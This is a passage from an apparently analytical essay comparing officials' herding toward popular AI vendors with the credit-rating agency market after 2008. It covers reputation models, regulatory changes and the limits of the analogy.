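Suppose two officials choose, one after the other, between the best-selling AI vendor and a lesser-known one. Each vendor is equally likely to turn out better. Half of all officials are good judges, who are right 75% of the time and always agree with each other. The rest are right half the time, by luck. If both officials follow their own views, an employer who later learns which vendor was better should estimate the chance that the second official is a good judge as follows.

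| | First official was right | First official was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second official was right | 64% | 50% |
| Second official was wrong | 17% | 50% |

If both officials are wrong, the second official's reputation stays at its initial 50%, because two good judges could both have made that mistake. If only the second is wrong, it falls to 17%. An official who is the only one to be right ends up with no better a reputation than one who is wrong along with the other.

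Suppose the first official picks the best-selling vendor and the second privately thinks the other one is better. The two views carry equal weight, so each vendor is still equally likely to be better. If the second official follows his own view, his expected reputation is about 33%, the average of 50% and 17%. If he copies the first, he keeps his 50%, even if everyone knows he would have copied whatever his own view was. He therefore chooses the best-selling vendor, and nobody benefits from what he knew.

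Being wrong together protects officials' reputations only if good judges tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, being right would raise the second official's reputation to 60% and being wrong would lower it to 33%, whatever the first had done. Shared mistakes seem plausible when officials judge AI vendors, because competent officials read the same published test results, and a misleading test would mislead them all.

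An official who follows this reasoning may also keep an agent that the organization would be better off dismissing. If he renews the contract with the best-selling vendor and the agent disappoints, officials elsewhere will be explaining the same problem, whereas he would have to explain an unusual vendor's failure alone. Unlike the firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, he may make the common choice even when his own evidence favours another.

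A popular vendor may be the best one, though, and it is impossible to tell from market shares alone whether buyers used good judgment or herded. The model also applies less well to an owner who runs the business and keeps whatever a better agent saves. A larger organization could weaken the motive to herd by having officials record their test results before they learn what others chose, and by judging the officials on the quality of their tests.

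### The ratings market after the crisis

Investors had strong reasons to abandon the three agencies after 2008, and Congress tried to make it easier. A 2006 law had already opened registration to more agencies, and the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act told federal regulators to remove their references to credit ratings. But the three agencies' share of ratings fell only from 98.8% in 2007 to 96.5% in 2012. At the end of 2018 it was still 95.3%, according to *SEC issues credit rating reports on NRSRO activities, examination results* (Maine, 2020).

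The two largest agencies' shares are almost unchanged in more recent figures. Egan-Jones (2026), a small competitor, quoted an SEC report in which S&P accounted for 50% of 2.11 million ratings and Moody's for 31.7%. By the formula used earlier for AI developers, these figures imply an effective number of agencies below three, slightly lower than the estimate for developers. They predate the newest staff report, which the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* dates to April 2026.

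These shares cover every rating still in force, including old ones, so they are slow to show a change. They may also make the market look more competitive than it is. Open Banker objects that they give an agency rating many bonds from one company the same weight as an agency rating the same number from many companies.

Smaller agencies have gained more in newer markets. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) cites an SEC figure that small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use. American insurance regulators received 8,229 filings with such ratings in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. The Bank for International Settlements has warned that ratings of private loans might be "systemically" inflated, according to a *Financial Times* headline in a list of press articles from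 ESMA (2026), the European Union's securities regulator. The warning suggests that having more agencies has not settled the old worry about inflated ratings, though it does not prove that newcomers are too lenient.

In 2008, New York's attorney general got the three largest agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront, whatever rating they gave. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for the best one, so regulators would also have to make agencies disclose every rating an issuer had requested. Upfront fees might also give agencies less reason to do careful work.

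The SEC also bars an agency from rating securities at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. This weakens a large client's threat to leave, but it is hardest on small agencies, which have fewer clients. In March 2026 the SEC refused Egan-Jones an exemption for what the company described as a single unexpected order. In August it declined to register Egan-Jones to rate asset-backed and government securities. Rules meant to keep agencies independent of their customers may therefore leave fewer agencies to choose from.

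Some evidence suggests that the agencies' conduct has improved. SEC examiners reported in 2013 that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods. According to Maine, the examiners had seen some improvement by January 2020. The study of government ratings found that stricter regulation weakened the tendency to inflate. Owlett (2016), a student thesis that repeated part of Griffin and colleagues' work using newer CDOs, found that CDOs with two ratings had fewer downgrades than those with one. However, S&P and Moody's disagreed less often about triple-A ratings than before, which Owlett took as a sign that issuers were sounding out the agencies informally.

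### How far the comparison holds

The manufacturer pays for its purchasing agent and bears the loss when the agent chooses badly, so it gains nothing by shopping for a lenient one. The ratings market is a closer comparison when whoever pays for or chooses the agent does not bear that loss. Suppose a vendor gave its purchasing agent to manufacturers free and charged parts suppliers a commission. Suppliers could then threaten to leave the vendor unless its agent favoured them, and competition between such vendors would make the favouritism worse. Similarly, a manager whose bonus depends on recorded savings might prefer the agent that records savings most generously.

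Language models may also have become alike for a different reason than the agencies' ratings did. Moody's and S&P held different opinions but published the same grade because their customers wanted it. Paying the agencies differently might have led them to publish their differing opinions. If models share a fault because they learned from the same data, changing who pays will not reveal a better judgment.

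Part of the agencies' failure resembles a fault in training. *Credit Rating Crisis* puts much of the blame on statistical models that did not allow for many borrowers defaulting together in a weak economy. The president of S&P told Congress that its historical data and assumptions had led it to underestimate the severity of what happened. An agency with no conflict of interest would have made the same mistake with the same data and assumptions. To avoid this part of the failure, an investor needed a different method rather than a different agency, just as an AI user would if every model had the same fault.

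Purchasing mistakes also usually show up sooner than rating mistakes. A bond may take ten years to default, but the manufacturer can audit last month's orders. Becker and Milbourn's argument about reputation therefore applies only weakly to ordinary favouritism, but more strongly to a rare fault that might stay hidden until the developer has replaced the model.

Seeing S&P's and Moody's original estimates would have warned investors about many CDOs, but the agencies published only the grades they had converged on. If the manufacturer runs two agents on the same order, it should therefore keep each from seeing the other's choice and save both answers before anyone reconciles them.
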